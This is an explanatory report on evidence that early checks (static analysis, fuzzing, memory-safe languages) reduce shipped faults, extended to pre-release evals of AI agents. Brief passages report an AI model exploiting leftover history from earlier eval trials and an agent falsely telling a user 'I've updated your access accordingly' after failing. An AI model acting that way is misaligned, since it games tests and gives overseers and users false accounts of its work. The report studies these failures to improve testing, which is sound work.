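In the model, developers introduce faults at a steady rate as they work, and each review or test removes a fixed share of the faults that reach it. Nichols set the shares and repair times from each organisation's records. To estimate what would have happened without static analysis, Nichols removed the tool's effect from the model and let the extra faults pass to the later stages.

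This calculation relies on the independence assumption discussed earlier. At C, the tool removed 38 percent of the faults that reached it, and system testing removed 40 percent of those that reached it, whether or not the tool had run. For every 100 faults, 60 would remain after system testing without the tool and about 37 with it, a 38 percent reduction that matches the tool's removal rate. If system testing would have caught all the faults that the tool caught, 60 would remain either way. Nichols acknowledges the simplification and says that different activities remove different types of fault.

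The records show that each tool found faults that earlier reviews or tests had missed, and that developers fixed them about as quickly as other faults found at the same stage. They don't show how many faults customers encountered, how serious the faults were or how many false alarms the tools produced. Nichols also left out the costs of licences and training.

The study provides little evidence about the effect of timing. C ran its tool on the build server after developers had submitted their code, later than A or B ran most of their analysis, yet the modelled reduction at C was more than three times that at B. The tools and teams differed too much for this result to be evidence for or against early analysis.

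### From nightly lists to code review

Even if early repairs are cheaper, users benefit only if developers make repairs that they otherwise wouldn't. Facebook saw a very large increase in repairs with Infer, a static analyser for its mobile apps and some of its server code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the company at first ran Infer once a night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported faults to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of these faults, even though the team believed that fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false alarms.

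The team then ran Infer on each change as a developer submitted it, and posted the warnings as comments in the code review. The fix rate rose to more than 70 percent, although the analysis and the rate of false alarms stayed the same. If a tool reports half of all faults, raising the fix rate from zero to 70 percent would remove 35 percent of all faults.

This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly run covered old code, much of which people had been using without obvious trouble, while the review comments covered only problems that a change had just introduced, which may have been more worth fixing. Facebook also counts a warning as acted on if any edit during review makes it disappear, which could include edits that silence the tool without removing the fault. Still, many such edits would be needed to explain a rise from almost nothing to 70 percent.

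Google was less successful at first, even after it moved its warnings into code review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, an analyser for Java programs. In 2006, Google ran it every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few developers visited. Next, a small team sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. During a week set aside for the task in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. Of these, they filed bug reports for 44 percent but fixed only 16 percent. Many of the faults were real but not important enough for anyone to fix.

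In its third attempt, Google posted FindBugs warnings as comments in code review, much as Facebook later did with Infer. Google dropped this system in 2011. Unhelpful warnings had made developers lose confidence in it. Each developer could also adjust the settings, so two people looking at the same change might see different results.

Google's later system, Tricorder, also works in code review but has stricter rules. Sadowski and colleagues count a warning, even a correct one, as an "effective false positive" if the developer sees it and takes no useful action. In code review, at most 10 percent of warnings may be effective false positives. Reviewers can press "Please fix" or "Not useful" beside each warning, and if an analyser's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10 percent of its "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team switches it off until its authors improve it. Sadowski chose this limit somewhat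 arbitrarily, though it matches the limit for similar systems at other companies. In January 2018, reviewers were pressing "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

The definition makes the people who write the tool responsible for warnings that developers misunderstand. One Google check warned developers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong. It was right every time. The developers had assumed that the function accepted the usual formatting codes, but it accepted only one of them. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

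When a tool can identify a fault with virtually no false alarms, Google makes that fault a compiler error, so the program won't build until the developer fixes it. Its engineers had found that developers ignored compiler warnings. Before switching on a new error, they repair every existing case in the company's code, often automatically, so that old mistakes don't suddenly stop anyone's work.

Google also surveyed developers, who considered 74 percent of the problems flagged by the compiler real, compared with 21 percent of similar problems found in code already in the shared codebase. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the gap to testing and review, which had probably caught the more important problems in the older code. If so, the compiler check saves developers time but prevents fewer failures after deployment than the 74 percent figure suggests.

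### Why developers fix what they see in review

Facebook's developers gave two explanations for the change in their behaviour. One was the effort of switching tasks. To act on a nightly report, a developer has to stop her current work, recall how another piece of code works and then return to her original task. During code review, she already has the right code in mind and expects to make corrections. To keep this advantage, the Infer team aimed to return results within about 15 to 20 minutes.

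The other explanation was relevance. A fault in old code may have no obvious owner, and the person who wrote it may have left the company. A warning about a new change goes to the person who just made it, who is probably the right person to fix it.

Google's experience suggests two more reasons why developers are more likely to fix problems found early. They hesitate to change code that colleagues have already tested and released, because the fix might break something that works. In code review, Google's reviewers also usually withhold approval until the developer has dealt with every comment, including the automatic ones, so ignoring a warning takes more effort there than on a dashboard.

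Clear responsibility for handling findings may matter more than reporting them quickly. Facebook has another analyser, Zoncolan, which looks for security and privacy faults in the company's server code. Some of its warnings appear during code review, but it also produces lists that security engineers search and sort outside review. When they find something important, they create a task for the product team. According to Distefano and colleagues, people acted on more than 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports, and the tool detected 43 percent of the company's severe security bugs. So reports outside code review can work if it is someone's job to read them. The FindBugs comments at Google reached the right developer at the right moment but still failed, because too many weren't worth their time.

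### Generating a test for each change

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since extended the approach from static analysis to tests that a language model writes for a specific code change, as Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. The model reads the change, its title and its summary, infers what the developer was trying to do and lists ways the change could go wrong. For each risk, it writes a deliberately broken version of the old code, then a test that passes on the old code but fails on the broken version. The system runs these tests on the new code. A failure means that the program behaves differently than before, either by mistake or by design.

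The hard part is telling mistakes from intended changes. Fixed rules and a group of language models rate each failure, and people then decide which ones are worth sending to the developer. She first receives only a short question, without the test, such as whether she expected a value to change from true to false.

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers in this way. Eight confirmed that the message had identified a real problem. After a detailed analysis, the team judged that four of these problems would have caused serious failures in live systems. Engineers added protective code for two of the other four and abandoned the change for the remaining two.

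This is closer to a count of prevented failures than the Facebook or Google accounts provide, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened. The team doesn't report how many serious failures got past the system during the same weeks. The numbers are also small, and the system examined only changes that another program had marked as high risk.

About 80 percent of the messages were false alarms, eight times Google's limit. Engineers said that dismissing one took only a few minutes, and Becker and colleagues argue that people can tolerate more false alarms when each is that easy to answer. They may be right, but the evidence is limited to 41 engineers who each got one question. A developer who got several a week might stop answering.

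The system also checked each day's changes overnight, so these warnings took far longer to arrive than Infer's. Developers probably still remembered their changes the next morning, which suggests that a delay of hours matters less than a delay of months.

### Repairing an agent

None of these studies measured repairs to the behaviour of an AI agent, so how far their results apply to agents depends on what a repair involves. If an eval shows the refund agent approving refunds the company doesn't owe when a customer keeps asking, the company could change the program around the model, for example by requiring a person to approve any refund after a second request. This is an ordinary software change that a developer can make and a colleague can review, so the lessons from Facebook and Google apply directly.

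The company could instead edit the prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Adding a sentence takes minutes, before or after release, but checking that it worked takes longer. If the agent gave improper refunds in a quarter of its test runs before the edit, it would have to pass 11 runs in a row before the chance of an unrepaired agent doing the same fell below 5 percent. If it gave them in one run out of 100, it would have to pass 299. The company also has to repeat its other tests, because the new sentence might make the agent refuse refunds that customers are owed. When the fix is a prompt edit, finding the problem early mainly gives the company more time to check it.

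Meta's method could suit prompt edits well. A company could run the same tasks with the old and new prompts and ask the person who made the edit whether she expected the differences. She would remember the edit well and would clearly be responsible for it. But if an agent succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts, two runs with the same prompt will have different outcomes 37.5 percent of the time. Unless the system compares many runs, she will keep getting questions about differences that her edit didn't cause.

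Early discovery could save the most money when the repair is retraining the model. A developer that traces a fault to the training data at an early checkpoint can change the data before paying for the rest of the training. After release, it may have to repeat some of the training and most of the final tests. Similarly, in Boehm's example, a mistake in the requirements becomes more expensive to fix as more work depends on it. However, later training might have removed the faulty behaviour without any repair.

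The reasons developers act on warnings in code review apply less well to AI evals. A code analyser points to a line that somebody wrote that morning. An eval shows that a model behaves badly, but usually not which training examples are responsible, and several teams may have supplied the data. If the company that built an agent rents the model from another company, it can't retrain the model and has to report the fault and wait. Even a very early finding could therefore have nobody responsible for fixing it. Facebook's assigned list of 20 to 30 faults may be a better guide to what happens to such findings than its 70 percent fix rate. Someone with the authority to delay training or change the data would need to be responsible for each finding, much as security engineers are for Zoncolan's.

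After release, the harm caused by delay depends partly on how the system reaches its users. Distefano and colleagues note that Facebook can repair its website several times a day, whereas a repair to a phone app helps only the people who install the new version. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is like the website. A model that people have downloaded is more like the app, except that many copies may never receive an update. In either case, the company can correct the refund agent's prompt in minutes, but this doesn't recover the money the agent has already paid out.

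## Whether software projects with early checks ship fewer vulnerabilities

There is little direct evidence that early checks reduce the number of vulnerabilities a project ships. Studies that compare projects have found small or contradictory effects, and it is hard to tell whether these come from the checks or from more careful developers. The clearest fall in shipped vulnerabilities was in Android, Google's phone operating system, but Google achieved it mainly by having developers write new code in languages that make one type of fault very hard to introduce.

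### Why vulnerability counts mislead

Nobody can count all the vulnerabilities a project has shipped. Researchers count the ones that someone later found and reported, so

reported vulnerabilities = shipped vulnerabilities × share found and reported

Suppose one project uses an early check and ships 20 vulnerabilities, while another has no early check and ships 40. The first project is popular, and outsiders report half of its vulnerabilities but only a tenth of the second project's. The public record then lists 10 vulnerabilities for the safer project and 4 for the other.

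Public databases can list only a tiny share of a system's vulnerabilities. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* that researchers who tested the medical records system described earlier found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the public catalogue listed 11. They also cite a study of the Linux kernel and the MySQL database in which 39 percent of the kernel's vulnerabilities and 62 percent of MySQL's appeared in bug reports but not in the common vulnerability databases.

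Vulnerabilities found by early checks can go unrecorded in vulnerability catalogues. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz, a free Google testing service, had found in 316 open-source projects. People rarely filed a catalogue entry for the vulnerabilities among them. If a project released one of these unrecorded vulnerabilities before fixing it, its users were exposed even though the catalogue has no entry for it.

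Even a perfect count of vulnerabilities wouldn't by itself show whether early checks reduce them, because the projects that adopt checks may differ in other ways. Developers who install a scanner probably also review each other's work, update old components and answer security reports, so their projects might ship fewer vulnerabilities without it. And if a team installs a scanner after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better even if the scanner has no effect.

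A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems. A large company could run the same scanner on every team's code, show the warnings to a random half of the teams, and pay the same outside testers to attack every release. Such trials are rare, and few companies would want to hide known faults from their developers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the public histories of open-source projects.

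### Scores for security practices

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that rates projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, giving up to 10 points for each of 18 security practices and a weighted average. Zahan and colleagues compared these scores with reported vulnerabilities for 2,422 packages, which are software that other developers build into their own programs. The packages came from npm and PyPI, public collections for JavaScript and Python, and had 5,916 reported vulnerabilities in total.

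The researchers fitted four statistical models that predicted the number of vulnerabilities from the scores for individual practices. Three explained between 9 and 12 percent of the variation, and the fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package. A fifth model used only the overall score and explained 4 percent. In that model, each extra point was associated with 0.5 *more* reported vulnerabilities, compared with an average of about two per package.

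Zahan and colleagues suggest that popularity may explain the result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads in a year, and widely used software attracts more researchers and attackers. Good practices may also help people find and report faults, or projects may adopt them after a run of vulnerabilities. The data can't rule out this last possibility, because the scores reflected the previous 90 days, while the vulnerabilities had accumulated over each package's whole life. The practices may also do little to reduce the number of faults that ship. The study did not control for popularity, size or age, so its results fit all of these explanations.

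The choice of packages is also a problem because the researchers started with about 958,000 that had scores and kept only those with at least one reported vulnerability. If a practice had prevented every vulnerability in a package, that package would not be in the sample.

They still recommend four practices: active maintenance, code review, a published security policy, and branch protection, which restricts who can change the main copy of the code and how. They expect packages that adopt these practices to become more secure, because the practices ranked as the most important in their models. But a practice can rank highly because it predicts more vulnerabilities, so the ranking doesn't support that expectation.

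The study also provides very little evidence about early checks, because most of them were missing from its data. The Scorecard team had left static analysis and CI tests out of its published scores, since scoring them for so many projects took too many resources. The table lists the items that are early checks or help to enforce them, and shows how the 2022 study and a larger one from 2025 treated them.

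| Scorecard item | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | No data | Included, not in the top five |
| Automatic tests in CI | No data | No data |
| Fuzzing (testing with random inputs) | Dropped, too many missing scores | Included, not in the top five |
| Code review before a change is accepted | Included | Included, ranked first |
| Branch protection | Included | Included, ranked third |

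Most of the other items record things like whether the project has a maintainer, a licence or signed releases. These may be good practices, but they don't involve searching the code for faults.

### A larger study with the opposite result

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, corrected several of these problems and found that higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. They studied 146,951 npm packages, including packages with no known vulnerabilities, and accounted for each one's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies (the other packages it uses). They counted only vulnerabilities that were still open when they measured the scores, including those in dependencies.

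They then matched packages that scored above the median with similar packages that scored below it. The high scorers had an estimated 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than their matches, and the average across all packages was 16.4. The direction of the result is clearer than its size. Zahan and Williams also interpret a regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each additional point of score, but coefficients in the type of model they used normally describe proportional changes.

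This is stronger evidence than the 2022 study, but it concerns a somewhat different question. A known vulnerability in a dependency often stays open because nobody has installed the update, so a team can do well on this measure by updating its dependencies, without finding any faults in its own code. The overall Scorecard score also includes an item for unfixed vulnerabilities, and if that item was not removed, part of the association is automatic.

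The results for individual practices give little evidence that early checks reduce vulnerabilities. The five practices that best predicted the number of vulnerabilities included having a licence, but not static analysis or fuzzing. A licence can't prevent a vulnerability, so some of these practices are probably just signs of a well-kept project. Few npm packages use most of the practices, which would also make a real benefit hard to detect.

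In the matched comparison, projects that used code review, the best predictor, had more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams think this is because reviewers find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. They may be right, but the same result could appear if projects that use code review are more complicated in ways the matching didn't account for. The data come from a single moment, so they can't show whether the count rose or fell after a project introduced reviews.

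### Projects with a static analyser in the build

Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2019), in *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution*, followed 54 Apache Software Foundation Java projects for up to 17 years. They compared years when a project's automatic build included PMD, a free static analyser, with years when it did not. They left out years when a project added or removed PMD.

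In the 132 project-years with PMD, developers and users reported a median of 0.90 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 1.68 in the 249 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers classify the effect as small because the two groups overlapped a lot. The counts include bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities.

If PMD caused the difference, developers would probably have cleared its warnings faster in the years when they used it, but the number of warnings per line followed much the same trend with and without PMD. The total number of warnings grew more slowly in the PMD years, which could mean developers were keeping new code cleaner. Trautsch and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that developers who look after their code are more likely to use such tools and also write fewer bugs. Their comparison pooled years from all the projects, so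 it partly compares one team with another.

Two years later, the same researchers looked at individual changes in *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2021), using 1,723 bugs from 23 Apache projects. At least three of the four people who examined each bug had agreed on which lines fixed it. The researchers traced the bugs back to the changes that introduced them, ran PMD on every file in every version, and checked whether the affected files had more warnings than other files.

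Files where bugs appeared had slightly more warnings than other files that developers were changing. They typically had fewer warnings per line than the rest of their project just before the bug appeared, but this doesn't show that warnings are harmless or a good sign. Warnings per line had been falling for years, and had fallen more in files that developers were still editing than in old files that nobody touched.

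The difference was very small, with an effect size of 0.10 even for the 49 rules that a popular build tool switches on by default. If one change that introduced a bug and one that did not were picked at random, the file in the buggy change would have more warnings per line about 55 percent of the time.

Many of PMD's rules concern style and readability, so it is not a strong test of security scanning. A tool that looks for vulnerabilities might have a larger effect. The 2021 study also measured whether warnings and bugs occur together, not whether fixing the warnings prevents bugs. Still, these results give little reason to expect that removing PMD's warnings at random would have led to many fewer bugs.

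### Continuous fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and other errors. In continuous fuzzing, a server repeats this in short sessions as developers change the code. OSS-Fuzz, a continuous fuzzing service, has tested more than 1,000 open-source projects and helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025).

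That many repairs must have helped some users, but the total doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the projects would have shipped without the service. The trend in new discoveries may offer a clue. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) studied 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports and reasoned that if discoveries fall while a project keeps growing, its developers may be learning from their errors.

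But discoveries can also fall because the fuzzer has already found the old faults. A project may have years of undiscovered faults when it joins OSS-Fuzz, and the service finds many of them early on. Shirai and colleagues found this early surge in discoveries in about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. After the surge, discoveries would drop even if developers were making as many new mistakes as before.

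Fuzzing could be working even if the rate of discovery stayed steady, because developers might keep making the same number of mistakes while the fuzzer caught more of them before release. Developers may also miss chances to learn from the reports, since the person who introduced a fault fixed it in fewer than half of the cases that Keller and colleagues could trace.

Whether fuzzing prevents deployed failures depends on how soon it finds a fault. Keller and colleagues estimated the median life of a fault at 324 days, although developers took a median of two days to fix it once OSS-Fuzz had found it. Users had probably been running software with many of these faults for months, so the check came late for them. Ding and Le Goues had earlier estimated the median time to detection at five days. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's own records, whereas Keller and colleagues searched the project's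 history for the change that introduced the fault, which could be much older.

For a fault that appears after a project has joined, the shorter figure is probably the better guide. A team that hears about a fault within a week can often fix it before the next release, which is a good reason to think continuous fuzzing keeps some faults from users. But none of these studies compares the projects with similar ones that don't use fuzzing, and none counts the vulnerabilities that still shipped.

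### Android's change of language

C and C++, the languages of most of Android's older low-level code, let a program use memory it shouldn't. For example, if a program sets aside room for 16 characters and then copies in a name with 20, the last four overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker may be able to use this to take control of the program. These faults are called memory-safety vulnerabilities.

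Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Its compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. A Rust program also normally stops before writing past the end of a space, so the extra four characters don't reach the neighbouring data.

Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code unchanged. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety faults fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

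The number of memory-safety faults also fell, so their share didn't shrink just because other faults became more common. The security company ThreatDown gives Google's counts as 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many vulnerabilities. For 2024, Google projected 36, based on 27 by September.

These figures also give a rough count of the vulnerabilities that memory-safe languages don't prevent. If the 223 memory-safety faults in 2019 were 76 percent of the total, there were about 70 others that year, and the same calculation gives about 114 for 2024. So memory-safety faults fell by more than 80 percent while the others rose by more than half. If memory-safety faults had fallen simply because people were searching less, both numbers should have fallen.

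The comparison is imperfect because researchers may have turned to other kinds of fault as memory-safety faults became scarcer. Google was also making its older code safer during the same years, so the new languages probably didn't cause all of the improvement. But neither explanation seems large enough to account for the whole difference, and no comparable evidence exists for any of the early checks described above.

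The density of faults is also lower in Rust. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. A rate based on one fault is very uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval would be about 1.1 per million, around 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

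That ratio may overstate the benefit, because people have had many more years to find faults in the C and C++ code, and some faults in the Rust code may still be undiscovered. But the Rust code would need to have hundreds of undiscovered faults to reduce the gap to a factor of ten.

Vander Stoep also compared changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and the Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in code review. A rollback is closer to a deployed failure than a warning is, although the change may never have reached a phone. Developers also choose which work to do in Rust, and they may choose work that is easier to get right.

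### Why old code becomes safer

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, so it may seem odd that the number of faults had fallen so far. Google's explanation is that old code becomes safer as people find and fix its faults. If they do this at a constant average rate, the share of faults that remain after t years is

e^(−t/L)

where L is the average lifetime of a vulnerability. Google's simulation used a lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, about 13.5 percent of the original faults would remain, so the density would be 7.4 times lower than in new code. Lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source projects give a smaller reduction, by a factor of 3.4.

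New code normally brings new faults that replace the ones that disappear. If developers add 40 vulnerabilities a year and L is 2.5 years, the number in the system settles at 40 × 2.5 = 100, the level at which people also remove 40 a year. If developers start adding only 4 a year, the number falls towards 10, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

This argument also applies to early checks. A check that removed half of the new vulnerabilities before release would reduce the number towards 50. If it removed 35 percent, as in the earlier example based on Facebook's 70 percent fix rate, 65 would remain. Memory-safe languages have a larger effect because they prevent nearly all memory-safety faults.

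How much a check helps still depends on which vulnerabilities it catches. Suppose that 20 of the 40 new vulnerabilities each year are easy to find and would last one year on average, while the other 20 are hard to find and would last four. The total is again 100, with 20 short-lived vulnerabilities and 80 long-lived ones. Removing only the easy half would lower the total to 80, while removing only the hard half would lower it to 20.

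Old code also matures more slowly than Google's formula predicts, because the faults left after five years are mostly the hard-to-find ones. Code improves with age only if someone keeps looking for faults and fixing them, which is less likely in a project that nobody maintains.

### Finding faults and preventing them

Google credits the steep decline in Android vulnerabilities to what it calls Safe Coding, which builds safety rules into languages, tools and programming interfaces, rather than to early detection. In its account, the industry first repaired vulnerabilities after people reported them, then made them harder to exploit, and then used fuzzing and similar tools to find them sooner. These methods made products considerably stronger, but teams needed constant pressure to use the tools and fix the findings, and people kept finding vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code.

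Google says that this approach had already succeeded against cross-site scripting, although it gives no figures in that account. If a shop's website copies customer reviews straight into a page, for example, a customer can submit code in place of a review, and the code will run in the browser of everyone who opens the page. A scanner would look for every place where a developer forgot to make the text safe.

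With a safe interface, developers don't have to remember to make text safe before adding it to a page. The function that adds content to the page accepts only a special type of value, and only functions that make text safe can produce that type. If a developer tries to add the raw text of a review, the site won't build.

This is still an early check in one sense, because a compiler or other tool examines the code and blocks it if it breaks the rule. Both recall and the fix rate are close to 100 percent for the faults that the rule covers. The tool only has to check whether code follows the safe interface's simple rule. A scanner has to classify almost any code a developer might write as safe or dangerous, so it either misses faults or raises false alarms, as the example of the monthly reports showed. With a safe interface, developers sometimes have to rewrite code that was already safe, but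 nobody has to judge each case.

Prevention can have gaps too. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers can do things that the compiler can't verify. Android's one potential Rust vulnerability was in such code. Android's memory allocator, the software that gives programs their memory, had put forbidden areas around the data, so the program crashed when it wrote past the data's limits. This made the fault impossible to exploit and helped the team find it before release.

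Safe Coding also works only when someone can state exactly what rule the code must follow. Rust's compiler would accept a hospital program that lets every doctor read every patient's record. Developers still need reviewers and tests to catch faults like that.

The table grades each kind of evidence by how well it supports the claim that early detection reduces shipped vulnerabilities.

| Evidence | Design | Support for early detection |
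|---|---|---|
| Practice scores, 2022 | Comparison of packages without controls | None, since the main automatic checks were missing |
| Practice scores, 2025 | Matched comparison at one moment | Very weak, since the count includes outdated dependencies |
| PMD in the build | Years with the tool against years without | Weak, and for bugs in general |
| Continuous fuzzing | Projects over time, no comparison group | Moderate for removing faults, unknown for what ships |
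| Android | Before and after, with other faults as a rough comparison | Indirect, since the main change was prevention |

The Android case supports acting early, and of the five cases it comes closest to measuring how many vulnerabilities reach users. But a company that adds a scanner to its build shouldn't expect a similar fall in vulnerabilities, because the scanner will miss many faults and developers may not fix all the ones it reports.

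Companies that build AI agents can use the same distinction. Suppose the refund agent might reveal one customer's address to another. The company could run an eval many times to estimate how often this happens. It could also give the agent access only to the record of the customer it is talking to, so it never has another customer's address to reveal. This restriction still works if the model changes, whereas the eval would have to be run again. But the company can't write a comparable rule to ensure that the agent gives sensible advice, so it still has to rely on evals for that.

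## What tests of an AI agent before release can and cannot show

An eval can show that an agent usually does the right thing on the tasks in the test, but it cannot rule out rare failures or failures that depend on customers, data or permissions the test leaves out. More runs help find the rare failures, up to a point, and records of live use help find the others. How much this testing reduces the failures users see is still largely unknown, because the surveys that come closest to measuring it have no comparison group.

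### From a changed prompt to a decision

Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the refund agent's prompt telling it to be more generous when a parcel arrives late. When she submits the change, the CI server runs a set of evals, much as it would run a static analyser. Anthropic recommends running evals this way on every agent change and model upgrade.

Each task describes a situation, such as a customer whose parcel came nine days late, and the correct result. The server creates a copy of the shop with invented orders, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the order and may issue a refund. Each attempt at a task, called a trial, needs a fresh copy of the shop. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier trials.

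Graders then examine the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and every tool it used, and the outcome, which is the final state of the shop's database. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test designers didn't expect. Graders can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, then 95 percent after Anthropic fixed faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

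Finally, the server blocks the change if the score is below a threshold. Anthropic suggests expecting a pass rate of nearly 100 percent on tasks the agent already handles.

| | Static-analysis gate | Agent eval |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The text of the program | A sample of simulated conversations |
| Who judges | Fixed rules | Code, another model or a person |
| Effect of running it again | Same result | Possibly a different result |
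| What can make a pass out of date | New code or new rules | Also a new model, new data or new permissions |
| Meaning of a pass | No rule matched | The agent succeeded often enough on these tasks |

The third row makes it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose the agent handles 95 percent of customers correctly, and the gate runs 50 tasks once each and requires 48 successes. Even if the new sentence has no effect, the agent will fail the gate 46 percent of the time. If the sentence doubles the failure rate to 10 percent, the agent will still pass 11 percent of the time, or 30 percent if the developer may try up to three times. Rerunning a static analyser would not improve her chance of passing, because it would give the same result each time.

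Running every task ten times and allowing up to 37 failures in 500 trials would reduce both kinds of error to about 3 percent or less, but it would cost ten times as much.

### When the agent reports success and the records are wrong

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for checking the database as well as the conversation. It tested 18 models in ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace that researchers at Microsoft and several universities built for testing agents. The 507 tasks covered online retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two companies' internal support desks. Each model tried each task 20 times, and after every trial a program compared the database with the correct final state.

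In one trial, an employee who could read an admin panel asked for permission to edit it too. The agent tried to grant this and received an error because the employee already had read access. It should have revoked that access, granted edit access and opened a support ticket. It did none of this but told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly."

The researchers re-examined 79,853 failed trials from 12 of the models to see how many would have passed a weaker check. In 81 percent, the agent had used at least one tool that changes records and then ended the conversation as if the job were done. In 67 percent, its last tool call had also returned no error, so an eval that looked only for these signs would have passed them. The database comparison found a wrong value in 78 percent of the failed trials and something extra, such as a duplicate record or a change to an unrelated one,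 in 43 percent.

The 67 percent figure is based only on the last tool response, so it does not mean that most of these agents made all the right tool calls. When Li and colleagues classified the failures, an average of 80 percent per model involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent never recovered. In only about 10 percent, the agent changed the records without such an error but still left them wrong.

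A database check can miss false statements to the customer. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the agent's final message doesn't affect the grade, so an agent that paid a refund correctly and then told the customer that the shop had refused it would pass.

### Tasks that an agent completes only sometimes

Every model tried every task 20 times, so the ThinkingBox results also separate the tasks a model always fails from those it fails occasionally. The table shows the results for four of the models.

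| Model | Success on a single try | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

An eval that ran each task once would rate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 about equally, but they would cause different problems in use. Opus 5 failed 106 tasks every time. A single run would reveal all of these failures, and a company could send such requests to a person instead. GPT-5.4 failed 45 tasks every time but had inconsistent results on 334. It would pass many of those in a single run, so the company would have no warning that the same request might fail later.

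The mixture of dependable and undependable tasks also affects how much a large number of trials is worth. If an eval has M different tasks and runs each one n times, the variance of its average score is

(T + W/n) / M

where T is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only W/n, while extra tasks reduce the whole expression. Opus 5's score came from 10,140 trials, but its standard error was 1.9 percentage points, about four times what it would have been for independent trials. The 10,140 trials were therefore about as informative as 600 independent ones. For a fixed budget, a company that wants to know the agent's overall success rate should use as many different tasks as it can. It needs repeated runs to find out whether the agent can do a particular task every time.

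Models are also inconsistent on much simpler work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 sets of four that differ only in details like names or layout. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. From the six answers to each question, the researchers estimated that these five models would get all four questions in a set right four times each for an average of 86 percent of sets.

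If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. The best models did better because they made most of their mistakes on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got wrong some of the time.

A company that tests only one version of a request may miss mistakes that other versions would reveal. In one set of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which received 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions received a total of 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. A company that had tested only one of those three would probably have concluded that the models could do this kind of task.

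Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so their figures are not failure rates for ordinary requests. The models also had no tools and gave a single answer. An agent that has to look up an order, check a policy and pay a refund has more chances to go wrong.

The same study shows that the choice of score can hide a drop in reliability. Developers can often save money by having a model reason for less time. When the researchers shortened Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, the share of sets it could answer correctly all 16 times fell from 81 to 63 percent. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts stayed close to 100 percent, so an eval that accepts any success in several attempts would have shown almost no change.

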